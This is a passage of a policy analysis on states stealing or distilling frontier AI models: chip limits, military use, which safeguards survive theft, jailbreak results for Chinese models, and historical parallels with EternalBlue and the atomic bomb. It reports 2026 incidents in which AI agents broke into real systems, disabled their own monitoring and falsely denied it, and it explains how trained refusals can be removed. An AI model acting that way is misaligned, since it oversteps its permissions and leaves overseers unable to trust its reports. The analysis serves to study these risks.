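Epoch AI, a research group, reached nearly the same answer in 2026 by estimating how much fast memory Huawei could get for its chips, since a shortage of that memory is what limits production. It estimated 1.5 million Huawei chips with the combined power of 880,000 H100s, just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents. The top of Epoch's range was 6%. Epoch thinks the figure could stay at about 1% through 2028 if Huawei could use only Chinese-made fast memory. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* gives a figure below 1%, but seems to count only Huawei's newest chips and to compare them with the output of several American companies.

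These percentages cover one year's production by one Chinese company, and China has other sources of chips. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* lists Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu among the other Chinese designers, and Chinese companies also use imported, smuggled and rented foreign chips. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that found China had 14% of the world's high-end AI computing power and the United States 74%. By those figures, China has about a fifth as much as the United States, a much smaller gap than the 4% suggests.

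Imports could narrow the gap further. In January 2026 the US government began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese companies case by case. McGuire had calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in a year than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

Huawei's 1.5 million chips could run about 23,000 instances of K3 at 64 chips each. That is far more than a hacking campaign needs, so China's chip shortage would not stop its government from using a stolen model for one. Software could slow the government down for a while, because code written for Nvidia's chips doesn't run directly on Huawei's, and Epoch considers Huawei's software far less mature. The shortage hurts companies with many customers much more. Genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* reports that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions to Kimi because it ran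 short of computing power. A government could also take chips away from such companies.

### How long a copy stays valuable

A stolen model loses value as the thief becomes able to get an equally good one in other ways. Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, according to Just Security. A Chinese agency that stole the best public American model could therefore expect a Chinese company to match it about seven months after its release. Russia, which has no comparable AI companies, could then download the Chinese model if its developer published the weights. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers are becoming less willing to publish their best models, which would keep a stolen American model useful to Russia for longer.

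Nevo thinks a stolen model's loss of value matters if the concern is economic competition, though even then the theft might put the attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He worries more about someone using a model "to do something terrible", and a better model from the developer a few months later makes no difference to that risk. A model that could help someone make a dangerous virus will still be able to after its successor comes out.

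Hacking is different because defenders can fix the flaws that a model finds. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was very good at finding them. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. A thief who had copied the model in March would have found those bugs still unfixed, but by May many had been fixed, at least for people who had updated their browsers.

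That is one reason an unreleased model is worth more to a thief than a public one. A state can also use a public model through fake accounts, or distil it, without stealing it, but it has no such access to an unreleased one. Stealing a model before release also gives the state a longer lead. If Chinese companies match American models seven months after release, a copy taken three months before release stays ahead of their models for ten months.

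Banerjee thinks an internal model would be most valuable for AI research. He imagines a future GPT-8 that makes OpenAI's research five times as fast, and thinks stealing it could let a lagging country overtake the leader. This probably overstates the benefit for a country short of chips, because, as explained above, the shortage would still limit its experiments. Banerjee thinks there may be much less reason to steal an internal model if it doesn't speed up research. He also doubts that a thief could make money by selling public access, since a state such as Russia lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price.

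The Cipher Brief opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* adds that the victim's government may not know what an internal model can do, so Chinese hackers could understand American AI better than American officials do. Neither this piece nor Banerjee's post describes an actual theft, and both rely on reasoning about what a thief would want.

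### Documented military use

The public evidence of military use is mostly about China and concerns models that the military could download or query. None of it involves weights stolen from a leading developer.

In June 2024, researchers from China's Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities published a study in which they adapted Meta's Llama 13B, a model small enough to run on a single accelerator, to analyse open-source intelligence (information from public sources). *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report for the security company Recorded Future, describes the study. The researchers claimed that their model could support intelligence analysis and commanders' decisions, but they also wrote that the language models of the time made things up too often to be used directly for this work. The study is good evidence that Chinese military researchers experimented with Llama,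 but it doesn't show whether any unit adopted the result.

The evidence on DeepSeek comes closer to showing actual use. McFaul and Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, analysed thousands of AI-related purchasing documents that the PLA published over three years. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model to translate, extract information and analyse flight paths. In other notices, the PLA sought DeepSeek-based systems to control groups of unmanned vehicles, practise cyberattacks and produce propaganda. As the PLA's own documents, these are strong evidence of what it wanted to buy, but they don't show what suppliers delivered or how well it worked. McFaul and Bresnick say they can't draw comprehensive conclusions about adoption. Haver found a Chinese defence contractor that claimed to have supplied the PLA with an intelligence model based on DeepSeek. She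 judged it likely that the PLA was using DeepSeek for intelligence, but warned that sellers have reason to exaggerate.

The evidence on distilled models comes from a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which AsiaOne published as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) on 1 August. In one paper, researchers from PLA Unit 96941 had GPT-3.5 write summaries of computer code and trained a Chinese model on them, so that the model could run entirely inside military networks. In another, researchers at a university with close links to the weapons industry used Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for a model that sorts text and could be used to monitor social media.

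The drone examples in the same review are weaker evidence of copying. In one, the PLA's National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so it could run on a drone. Nothing in the account suggests that the original model was American. In the other, a target-recognition model ran on military hardware, but only in simulated operations at sea.

Much of the review draws on work by Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) gives references for the papers, so others can check them. Three of its endnotes are attached to the wrong claims, but each cited paper fits one of the other two claims. Reuters calls Unit 96941 a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based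 missiles.

Cheung argues that the papers show the least that China can do, because they appear one to two years after the work they describe and the military has good reason to keep its best results secret. Both points are reasonable, but we can't infer from them how much more China can do. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and by 2026 the PLA could download far better models from Chinese companies.

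## Whether a state would run the copy with fewer safeguards

A state that steals a model to hack foreign networks has an obvious reason to remove the safeguards that make the model refuse such work. It has no similar reason to want to lose control of the model, but there is much less evidence about how careful it would be to prevent that.

### Which safeguards go with the copy

A thief who takes the weights gets the trained refusals and whatever alignment the developer achieved, but not the filters or account checks. The table compares which of these and other safeguards come with stolen weights and with a distilled model, before whoever holds the copy adds any of their own.

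| Safeguard | Stolen weights | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Present, but removable | Patchy |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | Still left out | Depends on the copier's own data |
| Filters on requests and answers | Absent | Absent |
| Account checks and monitoring | Absent | Absent |
| The developer's later fixes | Absent | Absent |
| Staff's knowledge of the model's faults | Absent, unless the thief took test reports too | Absent |

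Z.AI, one of the Chinese developers that the September advisory accused of distillation, has itself described many of these losses. The company and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the risks of publishing weights. The guide points out that many standard safety procedures assume the developer can restrict access to a model, watch how people use it and withdraw a bad release. The developer also can't repair other people's copies, so a stolen copy keeps any flaw it had when it was stolen.

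The last row of the table is easy to overlook. Engineers who have tested a model for months may know, for example, that it sometimes reports checks it never ran, or that it does far more than it should when instructions are vague. A state that stole the model would have to discover these problems by using it, possibly for important work.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its trained refusals with further training. Bengio and colleagues add that the holder can also use the weights to look for weaknesses in similar closed models. Further training can also weaken refusals by accident. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three small models that already refused most harmful requests on harmless instructions and a larger model's outputs. The Llama model's failure rate on one set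 of harmful requests rose from 12% to 40%, and the Gemma model's on another set rose from 16% to 51%. The damage was usually smaller when the researchers formatted the training text differently. These models have two or three billion parameters, so the numbers may not carry over to a leading model. But an intelligence service that trained a stolen model on its own files to get better translations could weaken the refusals without meaning to.

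Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo, because the thief has to teach the model something it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by leaving dangerous biology out of the training data for fairly small models, and the protection lasted through a good deal of further training. But the models could still use the missing information if someone included it in their input, and a state with its own weapons scientists could supply it.

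The evidence on distillation is more mixed. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), researchers trained a general-purpose Llama model on answers from Meditron, a medical model, and then tested it with 50 harmful medical requests. It gave unsafe answers to 43, compared with 33 for Meditron and 23 for the Llama model before this training. The researchers concluded that safety does not transfer, but Meditron also gave unsafe answers to most of the requests, so the Llama model may have learned this behavior from it. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilled models leaked private information in 5% of cases in one test, against 22% for ordinary instruction-trained models, but produced stereotypes about twice as often.

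A student model can also pick up its teacher's traits from training data unrelated to those traits. A 2025 experiment demonstrated this, and *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) builds on it. In the 2025 experiment, traits transferred only when the teacher and student came from the same base model, so a Chinese company that distils Claude into its own model probably won't get Claude's good or bad tendencies this way.

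### Tests of Chinese models

In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure DeepSeek model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (wording designed to get round refusals), compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In simulated tests, some sent phishing emails and handed over users' passwords.

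CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the announcement to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The gap of 94% to 8% is too large for the department's politics to explain, but part of it may come from how the models were tested. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the testers ran the models from local weights. CAISI can't have done that with GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, whose weights are private, so it was probably comparing DeepSeek models without filters to American services that may have had them. The fourth American model, gpt-oss, has public weights. If the 8% is a simple average of all four, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of requests, so filters wouldn't explain the whole gap.

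A thief would get the American models without their filters, so a stolen Claude or GPT would probably be less safe than the 8% figure suggests.

In *Security Stress Test* (2026), the research group FAR.AI reported that DeepSeek's later V4-Pro refused every harmful request that testers made directly. But low-skilled attackers got past its safeguards 98 to 100% of the time, and a public jailbreak written for the previous model still worked unchanged. DeepSeek had evidently trained the model to refuse but had done little to stop attackers from getting around the refusals.

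Moonshot's models have also done badly. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026 which found that Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than leading American models. Anthropic gives no rates, and its paper argues for tighter controls on China. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a government study by UK AISI and CAISI (2026), found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or carry out attacks. In a small audit, Anzen Research tested K3 with and without a hosting company's filter and warned that some refusals came from the filter.

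Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the publicly available attacks hijacked it as an agent. But it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks that stated no malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from bare weights but left the American models' filters on, so this comparison is uneven in the same way as the DeepSeek one probably was.

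Anthropic also reports that in 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Some models are tested without their developers publishing the results. CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says CAICT's tests have found high risks, but most of the reported results are anonymous. Anthropic's count is good evidence that outsiders can't check these companies' safety testing, but weaker evidence that the companies don't do any.

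Companies outside China also have weak safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe.

All these tests measure which requests companies' models refuse. An army would probably run a model for a closed group of vetted officers, and might deliberately remove every refusal while closely monitoring the model's actions. Conversely, a model that refuses every request for a virus recipe could still run with far too many permissions inside a power grid. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving across the models it monitors while safety against loss of control was stagnating, so progress on refusals is a poor guide to progress on control.

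### Chinese rules and the fear of losing control

Chinese officials now write openly about losing control of AI. Xi Jinping mentioned the risk in a July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. DigiChina's *Forum* identifies this as his first known reference to loss of control of AI specifically. Its contributors were unsure whether he meant alignment in the sense safety researchers use, since Chinese officials also talk about control in politics and cybersecurity.

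The official guidance is more specific and shows that Beijing is aware of the danger. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from a standards committee that works under China's internet regulator, includes preventing loss of control in one of its five principles and has an appendix on managing the risks of agents. It also warns in its preface that AI has begun to improve itself and that people might be unable to predict or control its speed and direction.

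It is unclear how much effect this guidance will have. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the previous version was not binding, though it might indicate which standards and regulations were coming. That version already called for circuit breakers under human authority, according to Compliance Week. China does have binding rules requiring companies to register their models and undergo a security assessment, but the assessment covers a model's outputs rather than its capabilities. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* likewise found that regulators were more concerned with content than with loss of control, and that developers treated safety as a matter of compliance. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the voluntary safety commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, although compliance elsewhere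 was also patchy.

In August 2026, Z.AI delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking abilities, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. In its guide with Concordia AI, it also recommends stricter limits for models with public weights, since the developer can't correct a mistake later. The guide leaves out loss of control, though, citing a lack of substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. That seems too relaxed, because publication lets thousands of strangers decide what the model can access and how closely to monitor it.

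None of these frameworks clearly binds an intelligence service. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, and the European Union's AI Act similarly excludes military uses. The Chinese frameworks are useful mainly as evidence of what Chinese officials worry about, and some of those officials would presumably have a say in how the state ran a stolen model.

A government's fear of an accident at home is probably a better reason to expect care, and a ruling party that insists on controlling its army is unlikely to want software that disobeys. But a state that steals a model also has reasons to be less careful. Because the theft is secret, few people can know about the project and the state can't ask outside experts to test the model. If Chinese companies catch up with a public American model in about seven months, each month of careful testing also uses up a good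 part of the lead the state stole the model to gain.

### The original developers' own record

Events in 2026 gave good reason to doubt that the leading American companies were very careful, but a state that stole a model from one of them could still be less careful.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the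 models to conceal their actions.

OpenAI's agents caused other incidents besides the Hugging Face intrusion. One breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). In two other cases, reported in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed one of its models entered another company's systems during a test. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

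These are failures of control, which refusal tests don't measure, by the companies that know the models best. They make it hard to argue that a model is safe as long as its developer runs it, but they don't show that a thief would run it as safely. Someone who stole Mythos 5 would get a model with the same reckless behaviour, and would have had no warning of it before Anthropic published its findings. Anthropic also investigated and told the public, which an intelligence service would be very unlikely to do after a similar accident with a stolen model. The developer would therefore probably still run the model more safely than a thief, but by a smaller margin than the scenario assumes.

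### The developer's own government

A developer's own government may also want fewer restrictions. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government responded in February by designating the company a supply chain risk and excluding it from government contracts, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court on 9 March (Grogan, 2026, *The End of the Foundation Model Era*).

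OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. It accepted the principle of lawful use, but said the contract ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI also said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safeguards and keep its security-cleared staff involved. Such terms leave the developer in control of the filters and monitoring, whereas a government that had the weights on its own machines could remove both at any time.

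Grogan thinks governments will want to control the model on their own terms. He argues that a government holding the weights can do this because no supplier can withdraw the model. He counts this as an advantage for the government, but it also means that the supplier can't withdraw the model after discovering a dangerous fault.

The dispute was about who decides what a model may be used for, so it is weak evidence that the Pentagon would be careless about losing control of one. Autonomous weapons do bear on control, however, because they make decisions that people would otherwise make. The dispute also suggests that a foreign thief would not be the only one to want looser limits. A company that says its model is safer under American control has to include its own government in that assessment.

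### How the risk grows with each holder

The earlier example of five governments, each with a 10% chance of misjudging the danger, is one case of a more general problem that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg studied in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus, and each must decide whether to publish. They all want to do good, and each honestly estimates whether publishing would help. But it takes only one to publish, so the decision effectively falls to the most optimistic scientist, who is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

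The same reasoning applies to a dangerous model. Let *V* be the true value of running it at full power, which is negative if doing so is a mistake. Each holder estimates *V* with some random error and runs the model if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the errors are normally distributed and *V* is 1.28 standard deviations below zero. Each holder then has the same 10% chance of a mistake as in the earlier example, and the table shows how the risk grows if they decide independently.

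| Holders | Chance that at least one runs it recklessly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |

The developer also counts as a holder, so the first theft raises the risk from 10% to 19%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real chance for any government. They depend heavily on how obvious the danger is. If *V* is two standard deviations below zero, each holder's chance of a mistake falls to about 2%, and the chance that at least one of five holders makes a mistake is about 11%. The curse is worst for a model whose danger is real but disputable, and experts still disagree about the danger of today's models.

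Real governments wouldn't decide independently, because they would be looking at copies of the same model, with many of the same flaws, and might all be misled by the same reassuring test results. Suppose that half the time the model looks safer than it is and each holder has a 20% chance of running it recklessly, and that the other half of the time the danger is obvious and no holder does. Each holder's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance that at least one of five is reckless falls to 34%, from 41% if they decided independently. If all five always made the same choice, it would be just 10%, but all five would then be reckless together 10% of the time, compared with 1 time in 100,000 if they decided independently.

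Fear of rivals raises the risk instead. If that fear made each of five governments twice as likely to run the model, and their decisions were otherwise independent, the chance that at least one ran it recklessly would rise to 67%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that someone in this position give weight to what the others have decided, for instance by acting only if most of them agree. Thieves can hardly do this, since they don't know who else has a copy. In Yudkowsky's story, China and Russia decided to leave the code alone, which would have been a good reason for France to do the same, but neither could have told France without admitting to the theft.

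## Two earlier thefts of dangerous knowledge: the atomic bomb and EternalBlue

No state is publicly known to have run stolen weights from a leading AI developer, but states have used other dangerous knowledge that was stolen. In 2017 two governments built destructive attacks around EternalBlue, a hacking tool that had leaked from the NSA. In the 1940s Soviet spies stole the design of the atomic bomb, and after losing its monopoly the United States decided to build a far more powerful weapon. EternalBlue is the better evidence of how carefully states use a stolen copy, while the atomic bomb is more useful for understanding how a leader reacts when its lead shrinks.

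### EternalBlue

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files over a network. According to Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017), an attacker could run code on someone else's machine by sending it specially crafted messages. Microsoft published a fix on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted EternalBlue online. The timing suggests that somebody, most likely the NSA itself, had warned Microsoft.

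The WannaCry attack began on 12 May. WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without anyone's help. It encrypted each victim's files and demanded a ransom. It locked more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries, according to MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017). The Next Web's *US blames North Korea for global WannaCry cyberattack* (2017) gives an estimated loss of about $4 billion.

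At a White House briefing that December, Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, blamed North Korea and called the attack "careless and reckless". It had put lives at risk in British hospitals and hit computers in China, North Korea's main ally. Paying the ransom didn't unlock the files, so victims soon stopped paying. Bossert concluded that the attackers mainly wanted havoc, though they may have released the worm before it was ready.

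WannaCry stopped because its creators had left a kill switch in the code. The Christian Science Monitor's *North Korea is blamed for global ransomware attack* describes how a British hacker, Marcus Hutchins, found and triggered it. Bossert admitted that this was partly luck.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers spread it through an update to MeDoc, a tax program that many Ukrainian businesses used, according to the International Cyber Law Toolkit's *NotPetya (2017)*. NotPetya combined EternalBlue with Mimikatz, a French researcher's tool for extracting passwords from a computer's memory, according to a case study by Columbia University's school of public policy (Columbia SIPA, 2022). With an administrator's password, the worm could also enter other computers on the network, even those with Microsoft's fix.

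Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites a security company's estimate that about 80% of NotPetya's damage was in Ukraine. But the malware also reached multinational companies. Fortune (2018) reported that the shipping company Maersk had to replace tens of thousands of computers and servers, at a cost of up to $300 million. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion.

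Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018. The American statement called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" (Sobczak, 2018, *White House pins 'reckless' cyberattack on Russia*). Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that Russian computers had been infected too. That is a weak defence, because a worm that spreads through company networks can easily return to the country that released it. Neither government published all its evidence, so outsiders have to trust these attributions to some extent. Several other governments and Microsoft supported the American conclusion about WannaCry.

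### Why the copy-holders were less careful

Bossert said the US government uses the flaws it keeps secret only for "very specific purposes". He was defending the NSA, and outsiders can't check his claim, but there is no public case of the NSA putting EternalBlue into a worm. A spy agency also has a selfish reason for restraint, since every use of a secret flaw risks revealing it.

That reason disappeared once the Shadow Brokers published the tool. The flaw was now public, and EternalBlue became less useful each time somebody installed the fix, so anyone who wanted to use it had to hurry. By contrast, a state that secretly stole a model would have a reason to use it quietly, at least until it suspected that others had it too.

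Any government could download EternalBlue, but the United States has blamed only two governments for these worms. This resembles Yudkowsky's story, in which most of the thieves hold back but a single exception is enough to cause harm.

Microsoft's fix was the main defence, but many people hadn't installed it when WannaCry spread to hundreds of thousands of computers about two months after the fix came out. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military, and argued that intelligence agencies should report flaws instead of hoarding them. Bossert replied that the government already disclosed almost 90% of the flaws it found. Even if the NSA used EternalBlue carefully, keeping the flaw secret left every Windows user exposed to anyone who stole the tool.

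The theft of EternalBlue did not press the NSA, which developed it, to use it sooner, because North Korea's having the same tool gave the NSA nothing to gain from an earlier attack. The atomic bomb is a better test of whether a theft pushes the original developer to act too early.

### What the Soviet spies passed on

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist, joined the American bomb project as part of a British team. According to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, he first worked in New York on a method of enriching uranium, then moved to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in August 1944. He gave the Soviet Union extensive written data on the work at both sites. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, supplied sketches of parts for the bomb's explosives, and the British physicist Allan Nunn May handed over samples of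 uranium.

In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, a Stanford historian of the Soviet bomb, said that Fuchs probably gave the Soviets a fairly detailed description of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Fuchs also told them that plutonium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, which complicates the design of a bomb. Soviet scientists couldn't have measured this themselves because they had no plutonium. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was largely a copy of the American one. Yulii Khariton, its chief designer, told Holloway that they copied it because they were under pressure to be quick.

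Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project are fairly consistent. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) reports that Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who worked on the bomb, put it at one or two years at most. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated at least 18 months, and History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years. Flerov had reason to play down the spies' contribution and the committee had reason to play it up, so their agreement makes the estimates more credible.

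Espionage didn't save more time because the Soviet Union still had to obtain the materials and build the bomb. In August 1945, when Stalin made the bomb his top priority, his officials didn't know where they would get enough uranium. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were involved in the project, about half of them searching for or mining uranium. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, had first promised a bomb by 1947, but problems with producing plutonium helped delay it. Khariton recalled that 100 tons of uranium oxide found in Germany had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor.

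The Soviet Union also had physicists who could use what the spies sent. By 1941 Khariton and a colleague had used a paper that Rudolf Peierls published openly in Britain to calculate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the intelligence, but more slowly.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

The CIA estimated in 1946 that the Soviet Union would probably produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, therefore surprised Washington, although it was two years behind Kurchatov's original schedule.

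Less than two weeks after President Truman announced the Soviet test, Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged an intensive effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Its designers hoped it could release as much energy as a thousand atomic bombs. The commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, all hoped to avoid developing it. On 31 January 1950 Truman decided to go ahead.

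McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, described the final meeting in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" His advisers nodded, and he said there was no choice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already persuaded him by arguing in a paper that American restraint "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere", a claim very close to the lesser-risk argument.

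Historians disagree about whether Fuchs influenced this decision. An Oxford University Press article says Truman learned of Fuchs's confession days before the meeting, and HISTORY.com's *Truman announces development of H-bomb* (2010) lists the Soviet test and Fuchs's spying among the causes. Bundy thought the confession came too late to matter, as did Holloway in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*. The dates support them, because the Joint Chiefs had persuaded Truman by 19 January and Fuchs did not sign his confession until 27 January.

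Fuchs mattered more in March, when Truman ordered an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, found that the revelations about Fuchs definitely influenced that order. Advocates of the bomb, including the physicist Edward Teller, argued that Fuchs might have given the Soviet Union a head start.

So the January decision was mainly a response to the Soviet test, and for most of the debate American officials didn't know how much the spies had contributed to that test. The theft contributed to the decision by bringing the test forward a year or two. An AI company might likewise rush because a rival has caught up, without knowing whether the rival copied its model.

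### What the haste cost

The debate was secret and involved very few people. George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, didn't know how many atomic bombs his own country had. When newspapers began to report on the issue in January, Truman pressed for a quick decision so that public debate wouldn't force one on him. The final meeting lasted seven minutes, and he didn't read the analysis behind the recommendation.

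Nobody gave Truman a serious alternative. Two of the scientific advisers, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, had proposed asking other countries to pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb. They thought existing instruments could detect a test, so the pledge could work without inspectors on Soviet territory. Although the first full test was still almost three years away, there is no evidence that anyone in government studied the idea. Bundy didn't claim that Stalin would have agreed. He blamed secrecy and personal hostility between the advisers as well as fear of falling behind.

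The technical work suffered too. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist at Los Alamos, wrote a secret history of the project in 1952, which Hirsch and Mathews later obtained. Teller had urged a crash programme before anyone had properly checked his design, and within months calculations showed that the design wouldn't work. Bethe said those calculations could have been done earlier. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable approach only in 1951.

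It is harder to say whether the haste made the weapons less safe. In March 1954, the hydrogen bomb in an American test called Bravo exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The designers had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. More time might have exposed the mistake, but that doesn't show that the race caused it.

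The haste was probably unnecessary. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later compared the two countries' tests and concluded that the United States could have waited until the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test and still had time to catch up, protected by its much larger stock of atomic bombs. Bundy found this technically convincing, but thought no president could have survived the political damage if the Soviet Union had appeared to build the hydrogen bomb first. Truman also didn't have York's evidence when he made the decision.

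Truman's announcement seems to have hurried the Soviet Union as well. In the summer of 1949, Soviet scientists had recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb, but Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the project for Stalin, had not acted. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Beria asked for draft orders as soon as he heard the news, and Stalin signed them in February 1950. The Soviet Union was already researching the weapon and would probably have built it anyway.

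### How closely a copied model resembles either case

Stolen weights resemble EternalBlue because the thief gets a finished product, while stolen training secrets resemble Fuchs's reports because the thief still has to build one. The table compares them on four points.

| | EternalBlue | Atomic bomb secrets | Stolen model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | Almost nothing | Low for the documents, very high for a bomb | Almost nothing |
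| What the holder needs | Ordinary computers | Uranium, reactors and a huge workforce | Accelerators and some engineers |
| Can others patch it? | Yes | No | Not the model, but some flaws it exploits |
| Can it escape control? | Yes, inside a worm | A bomb can't spread or act by itself | Possibly, if it runs as an agent |

Stolen secrets can also mislead. Fuchs passed on Teller's early ideas for the hydrogen bomb, and Holloway reports that Soviet scientists worked on that unworkable design until early 1954. Beria at first suspected some of the intelligence from Britain was a trick. A state that stole weights, however, could run the model to see how well it worked.

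Distillation has a nuclear parallel too, because fallout from a test contains clues to the bomb's design. Bethe said British scientists had told him they discovered the key to the hydrogen bomb by analysing debris from a Soviet test. Hirsch and Mathews suspected that the Soviet Union had learned it from American debris in the same way. But Holloway reports that German Goncharov, a Russian weapons scientist who used closed Russian archives, later produced evidence that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from the first American test.

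The Soviet Union, which had every reason to fear retaliation, was at least careful never to use its copied atomic bomb in war. North Korea had much less to fear. The United States took seven months to blame it publicly for WannaCry, and Bossert admitted that the United States had little room left to increase pressure on the country. A state using a copied model to hack its rivals would be in a position more like North Korea's.

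Both comparisons are weakest on the question of escape. WannaCry followed fixed instructions and a single kill switch stopped it, whereas an AI agent can try something else when its first attempt fails. But it would be much harder for a copied model to spread itself, because a trillion-parameter model needs about 16 H100s and a worm can run on any office computer. The model could still break into other people's systems while running on the thief's servers, much as Claude models broke into outside systems during Anthropic's tests in 2026.

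## How a copied model changes the incentives in a race

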